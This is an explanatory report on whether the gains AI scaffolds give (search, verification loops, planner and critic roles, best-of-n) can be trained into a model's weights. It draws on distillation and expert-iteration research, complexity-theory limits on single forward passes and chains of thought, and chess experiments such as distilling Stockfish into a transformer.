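# Whether the capability gains from AI scaffolds can be trained into the model itself

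## What a scaffold adds, and what it means for a model to absorb it

A scaffold is software around an AI model that structures the model's work while it runs. It can give the model tools, have it try several answers, divide a job among several copies of it, or check its results and send back the ones that fail. Scaffolds often raise a model's scores a lot without changing the model. Developers can keep the scaffold and pay to run it on every task, or try to train the model to do as well without it. How well this training can work also matters for safety testing, because evaluators want to know whether a model's score with a scaffold is the most it could achieve.

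Many engineers call a scaffold a "harness". Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* distinguishes the two. It defines scaffolding as the layer of prompts, tool descriptions and memory that shapes the model's behaviour, and the harness as what carries out the model's tool calls. It also notes a broader use of "harness" to mean everything except the model. The distinction doesn't matter for absorption, so this report uses "scaffold" for both.

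### Models, training and ratings

A language model is a program that reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and continues it one token at a time. Its weights, often billions of numbers, determine which token is likely to come next. Training changes these weights, but ordinary use does not. A scaffold controls what text goes into the model and what happens to the text that comes out, without changing the weights.

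After training a model on a huge body of text, developers continue with more specialised methods. Fine-tuning trains it on a smaller set of examples, such as good solutions to programming problems. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Distillation trains a "student" model to reproduce the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The teacher is often a larger model, but it can also be the student model as it was before this training, running inside a scaffold. Most attempts to train a scaffold's gains into a model use some version of this method.

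Inference compute is the computation used to run a model, as opposed to training it. It grows with the number of tokens. A model that writes a chain of thought, meaning intermediate reasoning text before its answer, therefore uses far more inference compute than one that answers straight away, as does a scaffold that calls the model fifty times.

Most tests report the percentage of tasks solved. Board games and programming contests often use Elo-type ratings instead, which are based on Arpad Elo's chess-rating system. Only the differences between ratings are meaningful. A player rated *d* points above an opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), or about 64% for a 100-point lead and 91% for a 400-point lead.

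### A scaffold at work on one bug

Suppose an office's room-booking program refuses a meeting that starts at 10:00 if another ends at 10:00. A model has to fix this without breaking anything else, and the program comes with forty automatic tests. Without a scaffold, the model reads the bug report and the code, writes one patch and stops. If the patch fixes the web form but not the routine that imports calendars, the bug remains.

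A scaffold might handle the job like this:

1. It calls the model with an instruction to plan. The plan notes that the form and the import routine both compare times, and it proposes a new test for back-to-back meetings.
2. It starts a search by calling the model four times, separately, with the plan and an instruction to write a patch. The patches differ because the model picks its tokens partly at random. The scaffold runs the forty old tests on each patch and discards two that break something.
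3. It puts the two survivors through a verification loop. Both fail the new test, so the scaffold pastes each error message into a fresh call, gets a revised patch and tests again, until the patch passes or a limit runs out.
4. It calls the model once more, as a critic, to look for faults in the two working patches, and keeps the better one.

The scaffold therefore makes at least eight calls where the bare model made one. The planner, solver and critic all use the same weights and differ only in their instructions.

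Real scaffolds vary in which of these parts they have. An engineer at Anthropic built one with a planner, a generator and an evaluator, and asked it for a program for making retro video games. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5, working alone, produced an application that at first seemed to match the engineer's expectations, but its layout wasted much of the screen and the game characters did not respond to input. With the scaffold, the planner expanded the one-sentence request into sixteen features, and the evaluator clicked through the running program and filed bugs, using 27 criteria for the level editor alone. The resulting game was playable, but the run cost more than twenty times as much as the model working alone. This scaffold had roles and a verification loop but no parallel search, since it kept revising one program instead of trying several at once.

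Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed results from a public leaderboard of AI agents. Their list of scaffold components also includes memory management, written skill guides, majority voting and calls to other models. They found that the same scaffold can help one model and hurt another. Their results also depend on the baseline, and many of the scaffolds would have looked far better against a baseline without tools.

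That last point matters for absorption because a scaffold supplies both procedure, such as planning first or checking twice, and access to facts outside the model. For example, a model can guess whether a patch passes its tests, but only running the tests can settle it. *Training with Harnesses* (Zhao, Ma and Zhang, 2026) argues that weights can absorb habits of decomposition and self-checking, but not live access to tools. For tasks that need such access, researchers usually let the "bare" model keep a minimal tool loop, in which it can run a command, read the output and carry on.

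### Three senses of absorption

In the strongest sense, a model absorbs a scaffold when its immediate answer shows the gain, with no reasoning text and no extra inference compute. For example, it reads a bug report and writes the right patch at once. There are limits to how much a model can absorb this way. *Masked Self-Distillation* (2026) describes student models trained on grade-school mathematics to behave as though they had already been given some or all of a teacher's reasoning. Students trained with only a fraction of the reasoning kept similar accuracy while using far fewer tokens. But when the training covered all of the reasoning, the student wrote only about 70 tokens and its accuracy fell to 12%, lower than before training.

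A model can also reproduce the procedure in its own chain of thought. It plans, drafts a patch, notices the import routine, goes back and tries again, all in one long text. The model still does the same work without the scaffold, so running it may cost about as much. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) show that the length of that text can matter a great deal. They trained small models to work through arithmetic expressions that take twenty steps to reduce. Models that learned to write only a few of the steps performed far worse than the same models inside a search scaffold, while those that wrote nineteen or twenty performed as well as the scaffolded models.

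The remaining possibility is that the model learns to run the structure itself. It decides when to run the tests, when to start a helper copy and what to ask the helper. Software must still carry out these requests, but the model now chooses them. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, began with a scaffold that stores a very long document outside the model. The model can write code that reads pieces of the document and calls the model again on each piece. They then fine-tuned a model with 8 billion weights on 1,000 recorded runs of a much larger model in that scaffold, which raised the small model's scores by a median of 28% across four tasks. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot AI used reinforcement learning to train its model Kimi K2.5 to start and direct up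 to 100 sub-agents, though the company has not published the full method. Both gains still depend on running software, so neither model has absorbed anything if absorption means working without a scaffold.

Mixing these senses produces contradictions that are partly a matter of wording. Gai and colleagues ran a small open model, Qwen3-1.7B, on competition mathematics in a tree of calls, where the lowest calls propose solutions and the higher ones write new solutions from those below. With 85 calls, the tree solved 43.6% of the problems, against about 31% for the model alone. Student models of the same size, trained to write out the tree's whole transcript as one text, levelled off near 36%. Gai and colleagues conclude that this kind of training cannot carry the scaffold's gain into a model of the same class. *Harness-Zero* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like the opposite.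 Its model, Qwen3.5-9B, averaged 23.3% without scaffolds and 41.7% with specialised ones on three kinds of office and science task. After training, it reached 44.3% without scaffolds.

Both results can be right. The mathematics student had to fit everything into one uninterrupted text, and the proof that accompanies the experiment covers only models with no chain of thought or a very short one. Even in mathematics, using a student with 4 billion weights closed the gap. The model in *Harness-Zero* kept a command line as its only tool, so it could inspect a spreadsheet, run a check, read the result and continue for many turns. It mostly learned habits from its scaffolds, such as looking at a file before editing it and reopening it after saving. Such habits carry over easily to a model with a command line. The trained model used 27% to 87% fewer input tokens than the original model with its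 scaffold, because it no longer had to read long instructions at every turn.

### The absorbed share

A fair measure of absorption needs three scores from the same test. *EvoIn* (2026) has a tidy notation for them: the original model under its original minimal harness, (M, H₀); the same model under an improved harness, (M, H\*); and the trained model back under the original harness, (M\*, H₀). The absorbed share is the part of the scaffold's gain that survives at the end:

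absorbed share = (trained bare − original bare) / (original scaffolded − original bare)

A model might solve 20% of tasks without a scaffold, 59% with one, and 50% without one after training. The scaffold added 39 percentage points and training added 30, so the absorbed share is 30/39, or 77%. The share is 0% if training doesn't improve the model's score without the scaffold, and 100% if it raises that score to what the original model achieved with the scaffold.

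*Internalizing Agent Experience into Diffusion Model Weights via On-Policy Context Distillation* (2026) uses a closely related measure, the "signed internalization gap", which compares the updated model without its learned skills to the original model with them. A negative value means the updated model still falls short. In the example it falls short by nine points, which would be a small part of a 39-point gain but nearly all of a ten-point gain. Unlike the gap, the share accounts for the size of the gain.

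Applied to published scores, the formula gives very different answers.

| Test | Original bare | Original scaffolded | Trained bare | Absorbed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (Gai and colleagues) | about 31 | 43.6 | about 36 | about 40% |
| Predicting chemical ingredients (Ye and colleagues) | 12.0 | 38.0 | 30.0 | 69% |
| Spreadsheets (Ye and colleagues) | 31.0 | 39.0 | 44.0 | 163% |
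| Naming chemical reaction types (Zhao and colleagues) | 30.1 | 79.0 | 90.8 | 124% |
| Predicting criminal charges (Zhao and colleagues) | 55.3 | 60.2 | 69.5 | 288% |

The largest shares are the least reliable. On spreadsheets, the scaffold's whole gain was eight tasks out of a hundred, measured in single runs, so a few lucky tasks would change the share a lot. The share also depends on the scale used, especially when scores are close to 100%. If a scaffold lifts a model from 50% to 99% and training lifts it to 90%, the share is 82% in percentage points but only 48% in log-odds, which give more weight to differences near 100%. Nor does the share reflect how much reasoning the model needs, so a model that reasons for an hour and one that answers at once can have the same share.

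### The confound of general progress

If the share is above 100%, training must have taught the model something besides what it absorbed from the scaffold, since a model cannot keep more than the whole gain. As a control, Zhao and colleagues trained the same model by ordinary reinforcement learning, without a scaffold. It reached 90.0% on reaction types, almost the same as the 90.8% of the model that had learned from the scaffold. On criminal charges, the control training produced only about half of the improvement, so the scaffold seems to have contributed there.

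*Harness-Zero* has a different complication. A much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reviewed and corrected the student's steps during training, so the gain might come from the reviewer and not from the scaffold. Ye and colleagues tested this on the chemical-ingredients task. Training on the stronger model's own solutions left the student at 12%, where it began. Corrections by the stronger model without the scaffold's guidance gave 11%, and corrections with that guidance gave 30%. The guidance evidently accounted for much of the gain, at least when a strong reviewer applied it.

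Comparisons between one generation of models and the next rarely have controls like these, and the confound matters most there. Suppose last year's model solves 40% of a test with an elaborate scaffold and this year's solves 45% without one. The new model may have absorbed the scaffold, or it may simply know more and make fewer slips, in which case it might solve 60% with the same scaffold. Engineers remove parts of a scaffold mainly because of general improvements like these. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes harnesses as built on assumptions about what a model can't do, which go stale as models improve. When Claude Opus 4.6 arrived, the engineer with the game-making scaffold dropped the part that divided the work into short sprints, and the new model worked coherently on a music program for over two hours without it. This doesn't show that anyone had trained the sprint structure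 into the model. The engineer kept the evaluator because it still caught missing features, such as audio clips that users could not drag.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran into the same difficulty when it compared the best agents with minimally scaffolded models on software tasks. The gap had recently narrowed, but AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* leaves open whether this was because scaffolds were losing their value, the test was running out of hard questions, or scaffold builders had not yet caught up with the newest models.

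Putting the old scaffold back on the new model helps separate these explanations. If the scaffold adds as much as before, the model has improved without absorbing it, but if it adds nothing, the result is harder to interpret. When Zhao and colleagues reattached their scaffold to the trained model, accuracy on reaction types fell from 90.8% to 83.6%. The model no longer needed the scaffold, but ordinary reinforcement learning had raised accuracy on that task almost as much.

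## What theory says can and cannot be trained in

The method behind most attempts to train a scaffold's gains into a model comes from board games. It alternates between distillation and amplification, which improves a fixed model's performance by using more computation or structure on each task. Simple probability shows how much this loop can gain when everything goes well. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems need, shows some of the loop's limits.

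### One cycle of expert iteration

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) calls the loop "expert iteration" and tests it on Hex, a board game in which two players place stones and each tries to connect two opposite edges of the board. The bare model, which the paper calls the apprentice, is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible move in a position. The expert is the scaffold, a tree search that plays out thousands of continuations, guided by the apprentice, before choosing a move.

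One cycle goes like this:

1. The apprentice plays games against itself, and the program saves positions from them. Anthony and colleagues kept only one position per game, because positions from the same game are too alike to teach much.
2. The expert searches from each saved position. In Hex it ran 10,000 simulations per position, sending more of them to moves that were turning out well. Let n(s) be the number of simulations from position s, and n(s,a) the number of those that began with move a. The fractions n(s,a)/n(s) form the search's move distribution.
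3. Training adjusts the apprentice's weights so that its own probabilities, π(a|s), come closer to these fractions.
4. The new apprentice goes back into the search and steers it towards promising moves from the start. This makes the search stronger, and the next cycle begins.

The third step minimises this loss, summed over all moves a:

loss(s) = − Σ [n(s,a)/n(s)] · ln π(a|s)

Suppose the search sent 6,000 simulations to move A, 3,000 to B and 1,000 to C, while the apprentice gives these moves probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30%. The loss is 1.29. It falls to its minimum, 0.90, when the apprentice's probabilities match the search's shares of 60%, 30% and 10%.

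An older method trained only on the move the search chose, so the loss was −ln π(A|s). This discards the information that B was a reasonable alternative and C was not. A network trained on the full distribution predicted the search's choice about as often as one trained the older way, but it was around 50 Elo points stronger because its mistakes tended to be less serious. The next search also needs sensible probabilities for moves that the last one rejected.

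The apprentice only imitates the expert, so in one cycle it can become at most as strong as the expert. Its progress depends on how far the search is ahead of it and on how much of that lead the training transfers, which is the absorbed share for a single cycle. The loop can exceed the first expert because each new apprentice makes the next expert stronger. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which reached superhuman play in chess, Go and shogi, has the same design. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) describes AlphaZero's search as a policy improvement operator, a procedure that improves a given way of choosing moves. AlphaZero's network also learns to predict who will win.

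### Iterated amplification

In a board game, the rules determine who has won, so the search can look for moves that lead to a win. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes a training loop for questions that have no such test, such as which of two transit system designs is better. Its scaffold is a form of role splitting. A person, H, breaks a question into subquestions, copies of the model X answer them, and H combines the answers. The paper calls this combined system Amplify(X). X is then trained on the questions and final answers, so that it learns to answer the questions directly.

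Asking a person to do this millions of times would cost too much, so a second model learns to imitate H's part. Four processes run at the same time: H answers some questions with X's help, the second model learns from the records, that model and X together answer many more questions, and X learns from the results. At first X's answers are random, so it can learn only what H can answer alone. Once X can handle those questions, H can use its help to answer slightly harder ones.

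In one of their test problems, X can learn to follow twice as many steps with each round of training. A rule sends each of 64 items to another item, and the task is to find where an item ends up after the rule is applied k times. If X can already follow eight steps, H asks X where the item is after eight steps, then where the resulting item goes after eight more, which gives the answer for sixteen. Once X has learned to give the sixteen-step answer directly, H can get the thirty-two-step answer by asking two sixteen-step questions.

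The collaboration only has to help a little in each round for this to work. In these experiments, X was always less accurate than Amplify(X), as expected of an imitator, and errors also build up from level to level. If X is right 95% of the time, two independent subanswers are both right only about 90% of the time. This is absorption in the strongest sense, because X never learns to write subquestions. Christiano and colleagues describe the decomposition as something that training discards, and the model may arrive at a quite different method.

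Christiano and colleagues tested the idea on five small algorithmic problems, with a hand-written program in place of the person. Training took somewhat more steps than learning from correct answers and about twice the computation per question. They acknowledge that these tests don't show whether people can usefully break up real problems.

### What best-of-n can add

Best-of-n is a much simpler scaffold: sample n answers and keep the one that a checker ranks highest. Suppose a model solves a certain task with probability p on each independent attempt, and the checker never makes a mistake. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the scaffold succeeds with probability

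1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.2 and n = 4, this is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%.

The formula applies to one task at a time. A model with an average score of 20% might have a 20% chance of solving each task, or it might always solve a fifth of the tasks and never solve the rest. In the second case, best-of-4 doesn't raise the average. If the model has a 40% chance of solving each task in one half and no chance on the others, best-of-4 raises the average to 44%.

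If training transfers the whole gain, the bare model succeeds 59% of the time, and best-of-4 with this new model succeeds 1 − 0.41⁴, or 97%, of the time. The original model would have needed sixteen attempts to do as well, so two cycles with four samples each are equivalent to one cycle with sixteen, and three are equivalent to one with sixty-four. Imperfect training also raises the success rate, but more slowly. If the model keeps only 80% of the gain in each cycle, it goes from 20% to 51%, and then to 86%. Its absorbed share is then 168%, because its total improvement is 1.68 times the gain that best-of-4 gave the original model. Repeated cycles are therefore one way for the share to exceed 100% without an outside teacher, although the checker supplies information in every cycle.

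The distance between the original model and its best-of-n version is also easy to calculate. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To find it, one draws answers from the new distribution and averages the natural logarithm of how many times likelier each is than it was before. The KL is zero when nothing has changed. For best-of-n,

KL ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n

The derivation assumes that the checker gives no two answers the same score. An answer's rank is the fraction of the model's answers that score below it. The winner's rank is below v only if all n answers rank below v, which has probability vⁿ. The winner's rank therefore has density n·v^(n−1), while the rank of a single answer from the original model has density 1. The KL is the average of ln(n·v^(n−1)) over the winner's rank v. Since ln v averages −1/n, the KL is ln n − (n − 1)/n. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n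 alignment policy* (2024) uses the same integral and also covers models for which single answers have a noticeable probability, where the KL is smaller.

The bound on best-of-n's KL divergence from the original model is 0.64 for n = 4 and only 5.9 for n = 1,000. The divergence is lower when a checker only passes or fails answers, because many of them tie. Raising a task's success rate from 20% to 59% with four samples then takes a KL of 0.36. Best-of-n also can't make any single answer more than n times as likely, so with four samples a one-in-a-million solution becomes at most four-in-a-million. The target always stays close to what the model already does, so training towards it requires only a small change to the model, but a model that never produces the right answer gains nothing from it.

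### Why the checker has to be better than the generator

Real checkers make mistakes. Suppose one accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, and the model is right 20% of the time. Out of a hundred answers, the checker accepts eighteen right ones and eight wrong ones, so 69% of what it accepts is right, and sampling more answers doesn't improve that figure. If the model is right only 1% of the time, the same checker accepts eleven wrong answers for each right one, so harder tasks need a checker that accepts a smaller share of wrong answers. A checker that accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate doesn't improve the model.

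The checker has to tell right from wrong among the answers this particular model gives, but it doesn't have to be able to write the answer itself. A program that runs tests can often do this. It is less clear that a second copy of the model can, since it has the same weights and presumably many of the same blind spots.

Still, a model's probabilities can contain information that its ordinary output doesn't show. Suppose an answer can begin with either of two words, and the model gives the first a probability of 60% and the second 40%. After the first word, it divides its probability evenly among six continuations, so each of those complete answers has a probability of 10%. After the second, it continues the same way 90% of the time, so that complete answer has a probability of 36%. A program that picks the most likely word at each step will choose the first word and produce one of the 10%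 answers. Finding the most probable answer requires a search over complete answers.

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) uses "sharpening" for any process that shifts a model towards answers that the model itself scores highly. Beam search, which keeps several partial answers at once, approximates this while the model runs. Self-training does it by changing the weights, so the search happens once, during training, instead of on every task. The paper uses "hidden knowledge" for cases where a model's own scores rise and fall with the quality of its answers, but high-scoring answers are hard to generate.

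Sharpening works only as far as that relation holds. If a model gives the right answer 20% of the time and a particular wrong answer 36% of the time, sharpening makes the wrong one more common. An outside checker can correct this because its verdicts contain information that the model's weights do not. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning with such a checker teaches models anything beyond sharpening. Much of the dispute is about pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

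### The depth of one forward pass

A small KL shows that the target is close in probability, but not that the network can compute it. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, produces each token in a forward pass, which sends the input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer does many computations in parallel, but a single pass can complete only a limited number of steps when each step needs the result of the one before.

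William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal made this precise in 2023 by comparing transformers to circuits. They showed that circuits in the class TC⁰ can compute anything a transformer computes in one pass. These circuits consist of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. Their size may grow polynomially with input length, but their depth stays fixed. The proof assumes that the transformer has a fixed number of layers and that the precision of its internal numbers grows only logarithmically with input length. Such assumptions affect the result. Earlier work, which *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) reviews, placed a more restricted kind of transformer in the weaker class AC⁰, which has no majority gates.

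A standard test is to follow a sequence of shuffles of five objects and give their final order. This is easy to do one shuffle at a time. David Barrington proved in 1989, as *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) notes, that the problem is complete for a class called NC¹, meaning that it is as hard as any problem in the class. NC¹ contains the problems that can be solved by circuits of two-input gates whose depth grows logarithmically with the input length. It includes all of TC⁰, and most theorists believe that NC¹ is larger. If so, no transformer of fixed depth can solve the shuffling problem at every length in one pass.

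*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) expresses this in terms of accuracy. It defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any circuit of fixed depth and polynomial size can reach. However it is trained, a transformer that answers in one pass or a fixed number of passes can't beat the ceiling, so a vote among five immediate answers doesn't help. Meaningless filler tokens before the answer don't help either, because they make the computation wider but not deeper. For a version of the shuffling problem with 60 possible results, the ceiling is one in sixty, the same as guessing.

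They then trained small transformers on this task. With a chain of thought that recorded the order after every shuffle, the models were right every time on sequences of up to 128 shuffles. When He and colleagues replaced the chain with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as guessing among sixty possible answers (1.7%). Without a chain, models could track about eight shuffles with two layers, about 30 with four and about 110 with eight. The limit is therefore real, but a deep network can do a fair amount of step-by-step work before reaching it.

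A model that guesses is right one time in sixty, so best-of-n with about 53 guesses and a perfect checker would raise its accuracy to 59%. Even a model that was always right would have a KL divergence of only ln 60, or about 4.1 nats, from the guesser. Yet on long sequences, no amount of training could get a model to either level of accuracy in a single pass, if theorists are right about the limit on what a single pass can compute.

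Evidence from ordinary mathematics is weaker. When He and colleagues removed the chains of thought from four open reasoning models on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points. The models still solved between 13% and 33% of the problems, with the largest doing best. Nobody knows how accurate a model could become without a chain, so the drop shows only how much these models rely on theirs. A future model might need them less.

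The same limit applies to critics. A model that grades a chain of reasoning in one pass can check steps that follow easily from earlier ones, but it lacks the depth to redo a long calculation hidden in a single step. A scaffold's critic can often get around this by writing out its own reasoning first.

### What a chain of thought changes

Every token a model writes goes back in as input, so a chain of thought adds depth. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much this helps in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*. If the number of reasoning tokens grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the gain is slight. If it grows in proportion to the input length, transformers can solve a family of problems that includes the shuffles. With a polynomial number of tokens and a small change to the standard architecture, they can solve exactly the problems in P, those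 that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time.

For tasks that need many steps in sequence, fixed depth therefore blocks the first sense of absorption, in which the model answers at once. It doesn't block the second, in which the model carries out the procedure in its chain of thought, or the third, in which it runs the tools and helper copies itself. But the chain of thought has to get longer as the inputs grow. A proof by He and colleagues shows that no training method can compress the reasoning for such a task into a fixed number of tokens. That fits the arithmetic experiment by Gai and colleagues, in which models that wrote only a few of the twenty steps did badly.

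Some failures come from training rather than limited depth. In another test, He and colleagues had models write down the order only after every few shuffles, and accuracy stayed at the level of guessing unless the chain recorded the order after every shuffle. A four-layer model can track about thirty shuffles in a single pass, so it was deep enough to skip recording one or two. On a related problem where 100% accuracy is possible, models without a chain reached only 25% on long inputs because training did not find a circuit that solves it. However, *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) proves that transformers of fixed depth can learn some NC¹-complete problems when they use a chain.

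Even a polynomially long chain can't solve every case of a problem outside P. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group takes 44,850 lookups, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is much faster than trying all groups. The general version of this problem belongs to NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. If P and NP are different, no chain of polynomial length can replace the search in every case. A scaffold couldn't do the search in every case either, since it would have to make more calls than anyone could pay for.

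### Whether the proofs of 2026 changed these limits

The assumptions that TC⁰ differs from NC¹ and that P differs from NP are both unproven. AI systems settled many famous problems in complexity theory in the second half of 2026, which raises the question of whether these assumptions still stand.

The first assumption, that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, matters most here. The theorems of He and colleagues hold without it, but the low ceiling for the shuffling problem does not. If TC⁰ and NC¹ were equal, some shallow circuit would solve the problem every time. *TC0 wires*, an entry in a list of open problems, described the separation as unproved on August 10, 2026. The separation would follow from a certain lower bound on the number of wires in threshold circuits, but researchers have so far proved only a weaker bound.

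The autumn's proofs addressed related questions. In October, OpenAI's systems showed that randomness adds no power to computation with very little memory, one of hundreds of results that Fortnow discussed in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that concerns formulas made of additions and multiplications. Fortnow explained in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the result doesn't carry over to ordinary circuits, because algebraic circuits may be much weaker, and that the proof doesn't provide a technique for separating the traditional complexity classes. *Efficient adversaries* (2026), also from November, still calls lower bounds for explicit Boolean functions a central open problem.

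In October, OpenAI disproved one widely used assumption, the exponential-time hypothesis. It held that 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem about satisfying logical formulas, takes time 2^(cn) for n variables and some constant c above zero. OpenAI found a faster algorithm, which Fortnow described in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Any limit on training or reasoning that depended on the hypothesis now needs a new argument. The results on depth never depended on it, and the new algorithm is still far slower than polynomial time.

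P versus NP was still open in early December, when Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that he did not expect to see a proof in his lifetime. Scott Aaronson, another complexity theorist, is less sure about the timing but has hardly changed his mind about the answer. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), he reported that his confidence that P ≠ NP fell from 97% to 95% after the exponential-time result, then rose to 96% after the one on VP and VNP. The limits on absorption therefore still rest on conjectures that most experts believe.

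### Finite capacity

A search works on the current position and then discards the result. As *Policy Gradient Search* points out, it learns nothing that carries over to other positions, so the network has to do the generalizing. The Hex board that Anthony and colleagues used has 81 cells, each empty, black or white, which allows more than 10³⁸ arrangements. No network can store a separate search result for each one, so it has to learn regularities that predict the search's choices. Where the best move depends on details of the position that those regularities don't capture, the network will get the move wrong.

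The size of a model sets a firm upper limit on how much can be trained into it. A model with 1.7 billion weights of 16 bits each can hold at most 3.4 gigabytes of information, including everything it already knows. If a scaffold looks up entries in a terabyte of measurements that follow no pattern, training can put only a small fraction of them into such a model. What the model loses to make room depends on the training questions, which is why Christiano and colleagues stress that developers must choose these carefully. A larger model helps, as it did when Gai and colleagues switched to a student with 4 billion weights. But the number of weights needed can be firmly calculated this way only for patternless data, and for most skills nobody can calculate it in advance.

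Capacity limits absorption most in the first sense. In the second sense, a chain of thought helps somewhat, because a model that knows a procedure can work out a result it hasn't stored, but the model still can't produce irregular facts that never fit into its weights. In the third sense, it can look those facts up, so it only needs to know when and where to look.

### Information from outside the model

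Some of the information a scaffold supplies is in neither the task nor the model's weights. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, the expert H could ask "primitive questions", such as where the rule sends one particular item, and a source that was always right answered them instead of the model X. The amplified system learned about the specific problem through these answers. X could later do without them only because it received the full description of each problem as input.

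Without such a description, the student can only learn how often each lookup result occurs. Suppose a scaffold looks up the price of a train ticket and writes it into its answer, and a student trains on the answers without the lookups. The expert iteration loss is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's probabilities averaged over everything missing from the student's input. If 30% of the tickets in the training data cost £20, the student learns to write "£20" 30% of the time. Its answers have the right form and a plausible price, but nothing in its input determines whether the price is correct. More weights, layers or reasoning tokens don't help, because the student can't be more accurate than if it always guessed the most common price.

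Some tool outputs are not information in this sense. If a model has a program's full code and inputs, it could work out the output with a long enough chain of thought, so the obstacle is the amount of computation. But if the program queries a live server or depends on a library the model has never seen, reasoning cannot replace running it. Training can absorb facts that stay the same across tasks, such as a common library's odd behaviour, but not today's price or the contents of a file changed this morning.

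Missing information therefore rules out absorption in the first two senses, but the third is still possible as long as the model keeps its access to the tool.

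## Experiments in board games and planning tasks

In chess, Go and Hex, both players can see the whole board, so search adds computation but no information that the network couldn't in principle work out from the position. An experimenter can switch the search off and let the same weights choose a move directly. Because the network has no chain of thought in which to carry out the search itself, this tests whether the weights have absorbed the gains from search in the strongest sense.

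*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) tested one network with five amounts of search. Braun trained the network, which has 6.3 million weights, from random weights in 2.5 days on eight graphics cards, using AlphaZero's version of expert iteration. Its rating was 1658 without search, 2456 with 100 search steps per move, 2925 with 1,000, 3114 with 10,000 and 3251 with 100,000. Each step usually evaluates one new position. The first 100 steps added about 800 points, and the increase from 10,000 to 100,000 steps added 137.

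During training, the search used between 300 and 600 steps per move. Even after learning from millions of games played that way, the network alone was about 800 points weaker than the same network with only 100 steps of search.

### Training a network to copy Stockfish

A larger network can come much closer to its teacher. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained one to copy Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in about 530 million positions. Stockfish had 50 milliseconds per move, or about 1.5 seconds per position. Producing all 15.3 billion estimates on a single machine would take 8,864 days.

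A transformer with 270 million weights then learned to predict these estimates. To choose a move, a program runs the network once for each legal move and plays the one with the highest predicted chance of winning, without searching through the opponent's replies.

In a tournament between programs, this student was rated 2299 and its teacher 2711. That gap of 412 points gives the student an expected score of about 9% against the teacher. The student got every move right in 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, compared with 99.8% for Stockfish. Memorisation can't explain the student's result, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data.

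The absorbed share isn't much use here, because the student started from random weights and Elo ratings have no natural zero. The student absorbed 82% of the teacher's advantage counting from a rating of 400, but only 42% counting from 2000, so the remaining gap between student and teacher is more informative.

Several smaller experiments by Ruoss and colleagues suggest what limits the student:

- **Size:** Going from 9 million to 136 million weights added 234 Elo points. Doubling that to 270 million added only 40.
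- **Depth:** In small models with the same number of weights, puzzle accuracy rose from 55% with two layers to 81% with sixteen, then slipped to 80% with thirty-two.
- **The teacher's thinking time:** Giving Stockfish ten times as long per move didn't help a small student, whose puzzle accuracy was 84.0% with the short limit and 83.3% with the long one.
- **What the student predicts:** With the same number of training examples, students that predicted the chance of winning were about 250 points stronger than one that predicted only Stockfish's chosen move. Anthony and colleagues saw a smaller effect of this kind in Hex.

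The student received only the current position, so it couldn't detect when a move would repeat a position for the third time, which allows a draw. A separate program had to check for this. In won positions, where many moves had predicted chances close to 100%, the student also tended to make moves that didn't bring it closer to winning. If its top five moves all scored above 99% and Stockfish, its teacher, also evaluated the position as won, the program let Stockfish choose among them. The student therefore still had a small scaffold, which occasionally included Stockfish.

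The paper's best-known figure is the student's rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on Lichess, but its rating against other programs was only 2299. Its teacher, Stockfish, was rated 2713 on the same site, mostly from games against programs, so the 2895 figure doesn't show that the student overtook it. Humans and programs rarely play each other on Lichess, so the same rating can represent different levels of skill in the two groups. Ruoss and colleagues also suggest that humans resign lost games that a program would play on, and that programs punish the student's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

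### AlphaZero and Leela without their search

The same tournament included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that uses AlphaZero's method. Without tree search, either network can choose moves using its move probabilities, which takes one evaluation of the current position, or its prediction of who will win, which takes one evaluation per legal move. With search, both engines used 400 simulations per move.

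| Player | One evaluation | One evaluation per legal move | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| Student of Ruoss and colleagues, and Stockfish as its teacher | – | 2299 | 2711 |

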